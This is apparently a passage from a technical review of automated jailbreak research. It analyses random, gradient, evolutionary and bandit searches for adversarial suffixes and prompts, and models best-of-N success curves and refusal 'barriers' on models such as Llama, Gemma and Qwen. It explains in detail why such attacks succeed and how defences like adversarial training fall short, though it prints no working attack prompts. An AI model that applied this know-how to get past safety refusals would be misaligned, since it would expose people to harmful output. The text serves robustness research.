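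Random search could progress in much the same way if refusal depended on several directions, so its success doesn't establish that there is only one. The score is a single number however many directions affect it. If a model complied only after three separate projections had fallen, each fall could still raise the log-probability a little.

When the researchers sent the same prompt to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, the log-probabilities varied even with settings that should have removed randomness, so an apparent improvement could be noise. Suppose the toy score had random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the spread of the token shifts. Picking the best-scoring of 50 tokens would then gain about 0.8 per position instead of 1.1, and the search would need about thirteen positions instead of nine. The best recorded score would also be about 0.8 too high. Noise of this size would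 slow the search without stopping it, which fits the 96% success rate, but the recorded effect of any single token swap would be hard to trust. The table also gives no separate figure for search without a solved suffix, so it's unclear how much each ingredient contributed to the rise from 28%.

### How much did the hand-written prompt do?

In the toy example, a prompt that moved the request 6 of the 10 units would leave a margin of 4, and about one random suffix in 27 would work. A high success rate for prompt and search together may therefore be weak evidence of the suffix's own effect.

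How much the prompt and the search each contribute varies by model. On Llama 2 7B, the prompt did nothing by itself. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a random search on the same model with the suffix attached to the plain request, and human graders counted 26% of 50 AdvBench requests as successes after at most 25,000 queries each. Combining the prompt and the search seems to have worked better than using either alone, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and query limits.

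On Gemma 3 12B, most of the movement away from refusal came from readable instructions in the prompt, just as safety prompts can push a model towards refusal. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attached an unoptimised row of exclamation marks to 100 harmful requests, and the average compliance score was 2%. Adding Andriushchenko and colleagues' prompt, with the same exclamation marks, raised it to 72%. Replacing the exclamation marks with suffixes optimised on single requests added at most about 6 points. The suffixes were tested on new requests, so this probably understates how much a suffix helps with the request it was optimised for.

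Studies that keep the prompt fixed and change only the search are more informative. Sitawarin and colleagues improved GCG until it made Llama 2 7B produce an exact target opening for 94% of requests. When they removed the gradients and drew the candidate swaps at random, the rate was 78%, still above the original GCG's 56%. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 methods the same computing budget on four open models, including Gemma 4 26B, and ranked them by the best score each reached. The top method had an average rank of about 3. Replacing its gradient with random numbers produced the strongest gradient-free method, with an average rank of about 5, which was not significantly different from GCG's 4.5.

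Gradients help, but a search can succeed without them. If only a few tokens at each position could raise the score, random proposals would rarely include one, and a method without gradients would do much worse. The near tie suggests that helpful swaps are fairly common, as in the toy example, where half of all tokens push in the right direction. But a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token, so the tie may partly reflect a weakness of GCG.

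### Does a better score mean compliance?

The search tries to raise the log-probability of a particular opening to the model's reply, which is an indirect measure of whether the model will refuse. *AmpleGCG* (2024) examined the suffixes that GCG tries along the way and found that a suffix's score is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. But Ben-Tov and Sharif found that methods that reach better scores also get more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both can be true because a better score goes with more compliance on average over many runs, but only loosely for any one suffix.

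A model can begin with the compliant word and still refuse. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) reran the prompt-and-search method on ten models. On Gemma 7B, the search quickly made the compliant word likely, but the model often refused immediately after saying it. This happened only when the researchers included a safety-oriented system prompt. A suffix can evidently change the first word without changing whatever produces the refusal. A model can also comply without using the target opening. In one of the experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 6 of 37 successful replies repeated it.

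A badly chosen target can also make a model look more resistant than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the usual target didn't match the way Llama 2 normally formats the start of a reply. Correcting this raised the rate at which GCG got the model to begin with the exact target from 56% to 76%. In a test on Gemma 3 12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the stock opening with the one written by a copy of the model with its refusal direction ablated. The median universality of the resulting suffixes rose by more than half. Part of the apparent margin in a search record therefore comes from the difficulty of getting a model to say something it wouldn't say even when complying.

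The 100% success rates need similar care. Boreiko and colleagues used 300 requests and a different judge, and found success rates of 82% on Llama 2 7B, 95% on Llama 3 8B and 46% on Gemma 7B. Random search averaged 89% over ten models, against 28% for GCG. This does not compare the search rules alone, because random search used the hand-written prompt and GCG had only the bare request. The judge missed 18% of successes when checked against 2,000 human labels, so the true rate on Llama 2 7B could be 100%. The miss rate must vary, however, because the same judge gave a rate of 97% on Llama 3.1 8B.

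The choice of requests also accounts for some of the difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) breaks down JailbreakBench results for Llama 2 and reports that the prompt-and-search method succeeds on 100% of requests taken from AdvBench and 85% of newly written ones. Across these checks, the prompt and search together still usually succeed on most of these models, but the claim that they always succeed depends on the original requests and judge.

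### Starting from a solved suffix

On Llama 2 7B, random search starting from its ordinary point worked on half of the requests, but it worked on all of them when it started with a suffix that had solved an easier request. Starting with such a suffix also shortened the search, so that most requests on Llama 3 8B needed fewer than 200 steps and fewer than one in ten needed 4,000.

In the toy example, a search starting from neutral tokens would need eleven positions, or 550 evaluations, for a second request with a margin of 12. If the suffix from the first request shifted the second by the same 10.1 units, the search would need only two more positions, or 100 evaluations. If the model instead refused the second request along an unrelated direction, the old suffix would on average give no head start. The improvement on Llama 2 is therefore evidence that different requests share some of what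 a suffix has to change.

Gradient searches show the same effect. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) found that GCG converged faster from a suitable initial suffix than from random tokens, and suggests that the searches for different requests have components in common. Attention from the closing template tokens may be one such component, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that starting GCG from text that already attracted a lot of it gave the search a head start. When Ben-Tov and Sharif started searches on Gemma 3 12B from a hand-written instruction, median universality more than doubled, but the results varied much more from run to run.

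The shared component might be something other than refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues put every request to a given model inside the same hand-written prompt. A suffix that made the model follow that prompt more closely would help with every request, even if the model refused each one for a different reason. Separating the two explanations would require testing the successful suffixes without the prompt, or measuring the refusal projection with and without the suffixes.

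### A defence tied to one format

R2D2 is the exception in the table. Its developers made it from the open model Zephyr 7B by adversarial training, which means that during training they searched for inputs that broke the model and taught it to refuse them. In *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2, GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. Robustness improved against every attack tested, but less against some than others, and *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

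Random search at first did little better than GCG against R2D2. With the original prompt and a solved suffix, Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on only 12% of the requests. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a prompt with a different structure. It succeeded on 90% of the requests without search and on all of them with it. The same prompt was less effective on Llama 2, which suggests that the weakness was specific to R2D2.

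In the toy example's terms, the margin depends on the whole prompt, not just the request. Adversarial training had widened it for one format but left it narrow for another. The new prompt worked so well on its own that the search accounted for only 5 of the 50 successes, so the result is mainly evidence about formats. It doesn't show what the training changed inside the model. R2D2 may have a stronger refusal response to any request in the familiar layout, or it may have learned to recognise meaningless suffixes as a sign of danger. Either change would produce the 12% and the 90%.

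The problem persists in models trained since R2D2. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) reports that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests that are translated or put in the past tense. According to the paper, existing methods are good at finding the worst perturbation close to each training prompt, but they neglect the need for training prompts that cover the many ways people can ask for something. To cover more of them, Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts likely to precede a given harmful answer. Their models withstood attacks considerably better than models trained on a fixed set of prompts.

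A failed search therefore doesn't show that no suffix works. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) demonstrates this with a harmless task where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". Fine-tuning and adversarial training made working suffixes harder for GCG to find, but didn't eliminate them. GCG succeeded with longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting point. Likewise, the search failed on half of the requests to Llama 2 7B until it had a better starting suffix.

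## What do evolutionary and bandit searches add?

Unlike random search, an evolutionary search can combine parts of two suffixes that each work a little, so it can show whether those parts keep their effect in a different suffix. A bandit search learns which prompt on a fixed list works best on a particular model, so it is useful for comparing models.

### Crossing two strings

The usual evolutionary search is a genetic algorithm. Suppose we want to find GARDEN, and a six-letter string scores one point for each letter in the right place. The population includes GARLIC, which scores 3 for its first three letters, and SUDDEN, which scores 3 for its last three.

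Each generation begins with selection, which favours high-scoring strings as parents, for instance by drawing two at random and keeping the better one. Crossover then cuts both parents at the same point and swaps their ends. A cut after the third letter turns GARLIC and SUDDEN into GARDEN, which scores 6, and SUDLIC, which scores 0. Finally, mutation replaces a random letter, so GARLIC might become GARLEC and score 4. The new strings then replace weaker old ones.

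In this example, crossover can cut the two words in five places, and every cut gives a child that beats both parents. With mutation alone, a search that starts from GARLIC and keeps only improvements needs about 275 tries on average, because the chance of a helpful change is 1 in 50 at first, then 1 in 75, then 1 in 150.

Crossover works so well here because each letter adds the same amount to the score whatever surrounds it. Suppose the score instead counts pairs of neighbouring letters that match. AAAAAA and BBBBBB both get the maximum of 5, but crossing them in the middle gives AAABBB and BBBAAA, which score 4 each because the letters no longer match where the halves join.

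This suggests an exact test of additivity. If the score is additive, swapping ends only moves points between the two strings, so the two children must have the same total as the two parents. GARLIC and SUDDEN total 6, and so do their children at every cut. AAAAAA and BBBBBB total 10, but their children total 8. A suffix search with crossover could run this test on its own scores, averaging over many pairs to reduce noise. It would need a score on which shifts can add up, such as the gap between refusing and compliant first words in *Logit-Gap Steering*. A log-probability is less suitable because it can't rise above zero, so it flattens as compliance becomes nearly certain.

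### Crossover against mutation

A rougher test is to compare the speed of the same search with and without crossover. If crossover makes the search much faster, that suggests parts of a suffix stay useful when recombined, but results from genetic algorithm theory show that speed is ambiguous evidence for this.

*How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2014) analysed the simplest additive score, the number of ones in a binary string of length n. Crossover made the search at least twice as fast as the best search using only standard mutation. The main term in the expected number of evaluations fell from e × n ln n to half that, or from about 1,250 to 630 for a string of length 100. So mutation alone succeeds in reasonable time even on a perfectly additive score, and a small benefit from crossover wouldn't be evidence against additivity.

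A large benefit from crossover doesn't prove that a score is additive either. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes a score, invented by Jansen and Wegener, that depends on the longest unbroken run of ones in a string. It isn't additive, because the value of a one depends on its neighbours, but crossover can still combine two strings with long runs at opposite ends into a string of all ones. A genetic algorithm with crossover finds that string in polynomial time, whereas searches that use only standard mutation almost certainly need exponential time.

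*Let's Get Ready to Rumble* (Sastry and Goldberg, 2004) compared mutation and crossover on additive problems, with the boundaries between blocks of the string known to both operators. It found that mutation was faster when scores were exact and crossover was faster when they were noisy. A mutation search has to score each candidate several times to distinguish an improvement from luck, while a population averages out much of the noise as it evolves. Many suffix scores are noisy, so crossover might help for that reason alone.

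Crossover might also help just by making bigger changes than mutation does. The "headless chicken" control tests for this by crossing each parent with a new random string. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) used this control in a search for small neural networks and found that crossing two evolved parents worked better than the control, so recombination itself was useful in that search.

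Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a comparison for refusal in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*. They evolved descriptions of a personality for the model to adopt, starting from 35 fictional characters, and scored each by how often the model refused 200 harmful requests. On GPT-4o-mini, they ran the search five times each with crossover only, mutation only, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture lowered refusals fastest, and crossover alone was slowest. Variety in the starting population mattered more than a good starting score, which makes sense if crossover needs parents that differ.

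However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether the effects of tokens add up, because a language model did the crossover by blending two descriptions into a new paragraph, and it could rewrite anything that clashed. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) also uses written instructions for its crossover, and reports that mutation tends to stall while crossover carries useful structure from one prompt to another. The suffix studies that swap actual tokens, described below, always use crossover and mutation together, so it is still unknown whether crossover helps a suffix search.

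On AdvBench requests, the best persona Zhang's team found cut GPT-4o-mini's measured refusal rate from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of harmful replies barely changed, from 4.8% to 5.0%. The persona was playful, and the model still declined requests, but by joking and changing the subject instead of apologising. The search had removed the usual wording of a refusal, which was all that its score measured. When the team selected for harmful replies instead, the harmful-reply rate on a second set of requests was 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected to avoid refusals.

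### One suffix for many requests

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper ran the first genetic search for suffixes in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023). They looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests, using only the text of the replies. They started from random tokens and kept a population of 10 to 30 suffixes. To score a suffix, they tried it on 50 randomly drawn requests and measured how close each reply was in meaning to a compliant opening, using a separate network to turn both texts into lists of numbers. Each search took 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

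The tests used two models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and requests held back from the search. Average success rates were 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna and 97.8% to 98.7% on Llama 2, depending on which network compared the texts. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% on Vicuna and 16.3% on Llama 2.

These figures are hard to compare with later ones. Lapid and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it began with the set opening and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases, and their prompt told the model how to begin if it knew the answer. One success printed in the paper, a reply to a request about poisoning a water supply, changes the subject to controlling crop pests. On the same Llama 2 model, the random search by Sitawarin and colleagues had a 26% success rate as judged by humans, even though it sought a separate suffix for each request. Lapid and colleagues' rates show that one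 suffix can change how replies to nearly all requests begin, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of each reply.

Even so, a universal suffix is evidence about the geometry of refusal. In the earlier toy search, where the margin was 10 units, the same nine positions move all 50 requests across the line if the requests share one refusal direction. If each request has its own direction, and a token's shifts along different directions are independent, good and bad shifts mostly cancel in the average that the search tries to increase. The spread of a token's average shift drops from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ √50, or about 0.07, so the best of 50 tokens adds only 0.16 units instead of 1.1. Twenty positions would add about 3.2 units, far short of the 10 needed.

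In an intermediate case with five directions, each responsible for ten requests, the best token adds about 0.5 and twenty positions add about 10 on average, so roughly half of the requests would cross the line. A suffix that works on most requests is therefore evidence that the requests share a small number of directions, possibly more than one. The shared component may also be something other than refusal, since Ben-Tov and colleagues link a suffix's universality to how strongly it dominates attention just before the reply.

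Genetic searches have continued, with less dramatic results. Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, evolved universal suffixes for two small models and tested them on 520 requests. They counted a reply as a success if it was much closer in meaning to the harmful target than to a standard refusal. On Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate was 5.96% without a suffix and between 12% and 20% with one. Suffixes made from readable sentences did best, at 19.6%, compared with 12.0% for random tokens, a difference of about 40 requests. Shortening the suffixes lowered the rate from 18.4% to 13.2%. That fits the idea that each position contributes, but Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the opposite trend on Gemma 7B once suffixes passed a certain length.

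The other model, Qwen 2.5 3B, already had a success rate of 92.88% without a suffix, and every suffix lowered it slightly. Anifer and colleagues appear to have used the base version, which has had no chat training. Suffixes evolved on Qwen still raised Llama's rate to 13.8%. A search on a model that rarely refuses can't have selected strongly for suffixes that overcome refusal, so part of the gain on Llama may come from something more general, such as pushing the reply towards the target wording.

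It's unclear why these rates are so far below those from 2023. The models and the judges differ, and the newer search used at most about 20,000 queries.

### How widely working suffixes are spread

A search usually stops at the first suffix that works, so its results give little information about how many others exist. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, addressed this by training a small network to produce new suffixes resembling 1,686 that GCG had found on three other models. They tried the network's suffixes on Llama 2 13B and counted a request as solved if any suffix worked. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each suffix had an independent 5% chance of working on each request.

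| Suffixes tried per request | Requests solved | Expected with a uniform 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that success is spread over a broad region, in which each suffix is fairly weak. The results support this. They stay close to the uniform case for the first 35 tries and then fall behind it, as one would expect if some requests are harder than others. If the network had learned to copy a few excellent suffixes, one try would have solved many requests and further tries would have added little. However, judging errors could account for part of the rise in success with more tries. A judge that wrongly passed one failure in a hundred would credit 63% of requests with a success after 100 tries, even if every try had failed.

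Finding a wide variety of suffixes doesn't imply a wide variety of refusal directions. In the toy search, any twenty tokens whose shifts total 10 succeed, so successful suffixes can share no tokens and still move the prompt along the same line.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A bandit algorithm solves a different problem. In each round, it picks one option from a fixed set and gets a result for that option only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to divide the coins between testing machines and playing the one that seems best. The algorithm faces the same trade-off, because a round used to test an unfamiliar option could have gone to one that has already done well.

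One common method gives each option a weight, and picks options with chances proportional to their weights. After each round it updates the weight of the option it tried:

new weight = old weight × e^(0.2 × reward ÷ chance of picking that option)

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and 0.2 is the learning rate. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, each with a weight of 1 and so a one-third chance of being chosen.

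| Round | Option tried | Result | Weights afterwards (A, B, C) | Chances in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | success | 1.82, 1, 1 | 48%, 26%, 26% |
| 2 | B | failure | 1.82, 1, 1 | 48%, 26%, 26% |
| 3 | C | success | 1.82, 1, 2.15 | 37%, 20%, 43% |

A and C have each succeeded once, but C ends up ahead because the algorithm had only a 26% chance of picking it and so gives its success more weight. Without this correction, an option that did well early would get most of the tries and so most of the rewards, even if another option were better.

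Regret is the success rate of the single option that turns out to have been best, minus the success rate the algorithm achieved while learning which option to choose. If C would have succeeded in all three rounds, the best rate is 100%, the algorithm's is 67%, and the regret is 33 percentage points. Good bandit algorithms are guaranteed to shrink this gap towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

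### Seventy methods on fifteen models

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026, Indian Institute of Technology Bombay) uses bandits to choose among 70 known methods of altering a harmful request, with a judge's verdict on the reply as the reward. For each of 15 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters, the team trained the bandit on about 9,000 requests and tested it on 1,239 new ones. Trying every method on every training request would take over 630,000 queries per model, whereas the bandit needs only one query per request. To evaluate the bandits, the researchers ran all the combinations and judged about 12 million replies.

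With no method applied, the requests already had an average success rate of about 44%, so many of them were not difficult. The method with the best average across the 15 models raised this to 73%. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though, the methods that did best overall reached only about 6%, while one of the bandit algorithms found options that reached 49%.

Shukla and colleagues write that bandits outperform the best methods, but the comparison is with the methods that are best on average across models. A bandit that ignores the content of the request can at most match the best method for each model. Its advantage over the method that is best on average therefore measures how much models differ in which method works best.

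Within a model, the best choice depended much less on the request. The researchers trained the bandits on five subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and tested them on a sixth. The strongest bandit algorithm still averaged 84.6%, and every algorithm's average stayed within about 6 points of its result with all subjects included. Algorithms that also considered each request's content did worse, at 47% to 70%, though the researchers suspect this was partly because of how they represented the requests.

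Preferences learned on one model can still work on another. Those learned on Gemma 3 12B gave an 87% success rate on Gemma 3 27B, 2 points below the rate for preferences learned on the larger model itself. Some preferences also carried over between models from different developers.

After the researchers removed the 60 methods with the best averages, the bandits gained little over using no method. Several still reached a success rate of about 50% with the remaining ten methods, compared with 20% for choosing among those ten at random, but the unaltered requests succeeded 44% of the time. Random choice did worse than the unaltered requests, so some methods make compliance less likely, perhaps because the model can no longer make sense of the request.

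### Shared components and separate routes

Universal suffixes suggest that a model's refusals of different requests share a component. The best option differs between models, which suggests that there are several routes to compliance and that the easiest one depends on the model. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about requests within a model and the second is about differences between models.

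A single model also appears to have several routes past refusal. When the bandit could try five different methods on each request, the average success rate rose as high as 97%. Different methods succeeded on different requests, although judging errors may have added a few points to the rate. The extra successes did not come from repeated sampling, because the models always gave the same reply to the same prompt. Similarly, different directions in Gemma 2 2B's refusal cone got answers to different requests.

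Two ways of changing a prompt's text may move it along the same direction inside the model, even if they work on different requests. Suppose two requests each lie 10 units from the refusal boundary, on the refused side. One method moves the first request 12 units along the shared direction toward the boundary and the second 8. Another moves the first 8 units and the second 12, so each method gets only one request across the boundary.

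Training could also explain why the most effective options against gpt-oss-20b are unusual. If a developer trains a model to resist widely known methods, less familiar ones will work best, even if the model represents refusal the same way other models do. The adversarially trained model R2D2 showed this kind of pattern, resisting one prompt format but not another.

Bandits are also poorly suited to exploring the space of possible prompts. For each model, the IIT Bombay experiment gives success rates for 70 known methods, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The bandit never makes a small change to a prompt, so it can't show whether the score rises gradually towards compliance or whether the effects of tokens add up. It can also miss whole mechanisms. If a model had five independent refusal directions and the known methods affected only two, the results wouldn't reveal the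 other three.

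## What does success over many random tries say about the barrier?

The searches described so far use the result of one try to choose the next. Random variation instead makes a new random change to the original prompt each time and records whether the model complies. Because each try is independent, the order doesn't matter, and the record only shows how often each request succeeded.

Each request has some chance p of succeeding on a single random try, and the share of tries that succeed estimates p directly. The request's barrier is −log p, using the natural logarithm. A request that succeeds once in ten tries has a barrier of 2.3, and one that succeeds once in a thousand has a barrier of 6.9. A record of random tries can't show whether small improvements lead to bigger ones.

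In the toy model of random search, a random suffix worked about 4 times in a million on a request 10 units inside the refused side, which is a barrier of 12.4. At 20 units, the barrier would be about 43, but if random tokens also moved the prompt twice as far, the barrier would return to 12.4. The barrier measures a request's distance from the boundary relative to how far random changes move the prompt, so different geometries can produce the same barrier.

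### The success curve

For one request, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the requests gives the share that still fail after N tries, so:

success rate after N tries = 1 − mean over requests of (1 − p)ᴺ

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same average for ordinary tasks. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) states that this average assumes the tries are independent and the check on each answer is always correct.

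Suppose half the requests are easy, with p = 0.1, and half are hard, with p = 0.001. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every request instead had the average, p = 0.0505.

| Tries | Easy requests still failing | Hard requests still failing | Success rate | Success rate with equal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 55% | 99% |
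| 1,000 | about 0% | 37% | 82% | about 100% |

The two sets of requests have the same success rate on the first try but very different rates after 100, so the curve contains information about how widely the barriers vary. After N tries, nearly all requests with barriers well below log N have succeeded, and few with barriers well above it have. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, which is between the two barriers in the example. The rise in the curve between 100 and 1,000 tries roughly measures how many requests have barriers between 4.6 and 6.9.

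### An apparent power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, recorded success curves for 159 HarmBench requests on several commercial and open models, with up to 10,000 random variations of each request. For most models, the curves looked like this:

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in N divides the left-hand side by the same factor. If b is 0.3, the factor is 2. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the failure rate. Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rates for text prompts after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

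Hughes and colleagues also found that altered prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, so success depends partly on which reply happens to be sampled. Requests that took many tries on one model tended to take many on others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so the request itself partly determines how high the barrier is.

The power law is puzzling because the failure rate for a single request, (1 − p)ᴺ, falls exponentially. In the example, the rate for an easy request drops from 35% after 10 tries to 0.003% after 100. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues, and for individual problems in a set of 128 mathematics problems that models had attempted many times. The power law appeared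 only when failure rates were averaged across requests or problems.

The power law comes from how p, the chance that a single try succeeds, varies across requests. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean of (1 − p)ᴺ is exactly 1 ÷ (N + 1), so about 9% of requests still fail after 10 tries, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. That is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though each request's failure rate falls exponentially. As N grows, the remaining failures come from fewer requests with lower p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if, close to p = 0, the number of requests at each value of p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, no other distribution of p produces that power law.

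This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a failure rate that fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the available tries, so the set contained no requests with the tiny values of p required for a power law.

A power law isn't evidence about refusal in particular, because mathematics problems produce the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that it reflects benchmark designers' preference for a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in tidy patterns. If so, the exponent partly reflects how the designers chose the requests.

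### Predicting from fewer tries

A hundred tries can't reliably distinguish a request with p = 0.001 from one that never succeeds, because the first will also fail every time in 90% of cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Every Beta distribution has the form near zero that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, so it leads to a power law. Once the exponent b is known, a result after n tries gives a prediction for N:

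failure rate after N tries ≈ failure rate after n tries × (n ÷ N)ᵇ

If 40% of requests still fail after 100 tries and b is 0.5, about 13% should fail after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, with three ways of varying the prompt, two models and two judges. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. When they used each request's observed success rate as its p, the average error was 12.04 points, because that method sets p to zero for every request with no successes so far.

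Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can reverse as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering letters did worse on the first try than suffixes from a specially trained model, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth. This can happen when methods differ in how their chances of success are spread across requests. Suppose one method has a 40% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the rest, while another has a 10% chance on all of them. The first method starts at 20% and can never exceed 50%, while the second starts at 10% and reaches 79% after 15 tries. Feng and colleagues therefore warn that their fitted numbers apply to one set of requests, one method and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

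### When failures fall exponentially

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled many replies to each prompt, with and without added text. Without it, failure rates followed a power law. With a GCG suffix, or with text from another automated method, they could fall much faster:

failure rate ≈ C × N⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵐᴺ

The new term is exponential, and m depends on the request that the model refuses most reliably. If some requests come arbitrarily close to certain refusal, m is zero and the power law remains. If the model instead complies at least 1% of the time with every request, the new term is 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.37 after 100 tries and 0.00004 after 1,000. An exponential fall means that there is a highest barrier, here 4.6.

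The exponential term was clear for Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger GPT model still followed a power law with the suffix added. Halder and colleagues think the difference depends on how strong the suffix is relative to the model's safety training. On their account, a strong enough suffix leaves no request that the model is almost certain to refuse.

They also propose an analogy with spin glasses, disordered magnets with many stable states. In this model, each possible reply is a string of +1s and −1s with an energy, and the likeliest replies form separate low-energy clusters, some of which count as unsafe. A suffix acts like a magnetic field that makes the unsafe clusters more likely. The model reproduces the change from a power law to an exponential, but its clusters are in the space of possible replies, so it doesn't predict where prompts lie in activation space.

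### A barrier in two parts

A single success curve mixes two sources of randomness, the change made to the prompt and the reply sampled from the model. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separated them by sampling many replies to each altered prompt. The main experiments used 400 AdvBench requests on two Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 100 random alterations of each request and 300 replies to each alteration. Smaller runs covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. In most runs, the alteration was random noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

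Biroli starts with the chance that one reply to one altered prompt is unsafe:

chance = e^−(α + η/T), or 1 if this comes out above 1

Here α is the part of the barrier that is fixed for a given request, and η is the part that varies from one alteration to the next. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The formula comes from the physics of a particle escaping a valley by finding a narrow pass and then getting over a ridge. More heat helps the particle over the ridge but doesn't make the pass easier to find, so only η is divided by T. Following Arditi and colleagues' single-direction result, Biroli assumes that one plane separates safe from unsafe text.

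The next step is to average over alterations. Biroli assumes that η follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are the most common and the average is 1/β. A large β therefore means that alterations face little extra barrier. The request's overall barrier E, which is −log of its average chance per try, then works out as:

E = α + log(1 + 1/(βT))

For example, let α = 2, β = 0.25 and T = 1. The varying part averages 4, so the two parts together average 6. But E is only 3.6, because most successes come from the few alterations with low η.

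Finally, requests differ. Biroli assumes that α and log β are each normally distributed across requests. Each model then has five parameters: the means and spreads of α and log β, and the correlation between them. These five numbers reproduced the success rates for different numbers of alterations and replies with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every request separately required 800 numbers and had an error of 3.4 points.

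Varying the temperature is a sharper test of the split between α and η. If α and η are both 2 at a temperature of 1, the barrier is 4. At 0.5, it should rise to 6 if only η depends on temperature and to 8 if the whole barrier does. Biroli fitted the model to Qwen 2.5 3B at a temperature of 1 and predicted its success rates at four others. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller when α was held fixed than when the whole barrier changed with temperature. This is good evidence that the barrier has two parts, at least in Qwen 2.5 3B.

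### Gemma and Llama

The table shows the fitted barriers at a temperature of 1. The third column gives the average η for a request with a typical β.

| Model | Fixed part (mean α) | Varying part (typical average η) | Overall barrier (mean E) | Spread of E across requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 7.2 | 2.75 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.81 | 2.5 | 3.07 | 0.55 |
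| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.14 | 8.1 | 4.40 | 1.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 0.69 |

The two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B show that chat training creates most of the barrier. It raised both parts and made requests differ much more from one another.

Gemma and Llama have similar overall barriers, but random noise affects them differently. According to the fitted numbers, half of the alterations give Gemma a chance above 5% of complying with a typical request, and none gives it a chance above 7%. For Llama, half give a chance below 0.5%, while the most effective give about 60%. Random noise hardly changes Gemma's chance of complying, so success depends mostly on which reply it samples. In Llama, most noise has almost no effect, but some of it removes most of the barrier. An experiment with only one reply per alteration would miss this difference, because it measures just the average chance, about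 5% for Gemma's typical request and 8% for Llama's.

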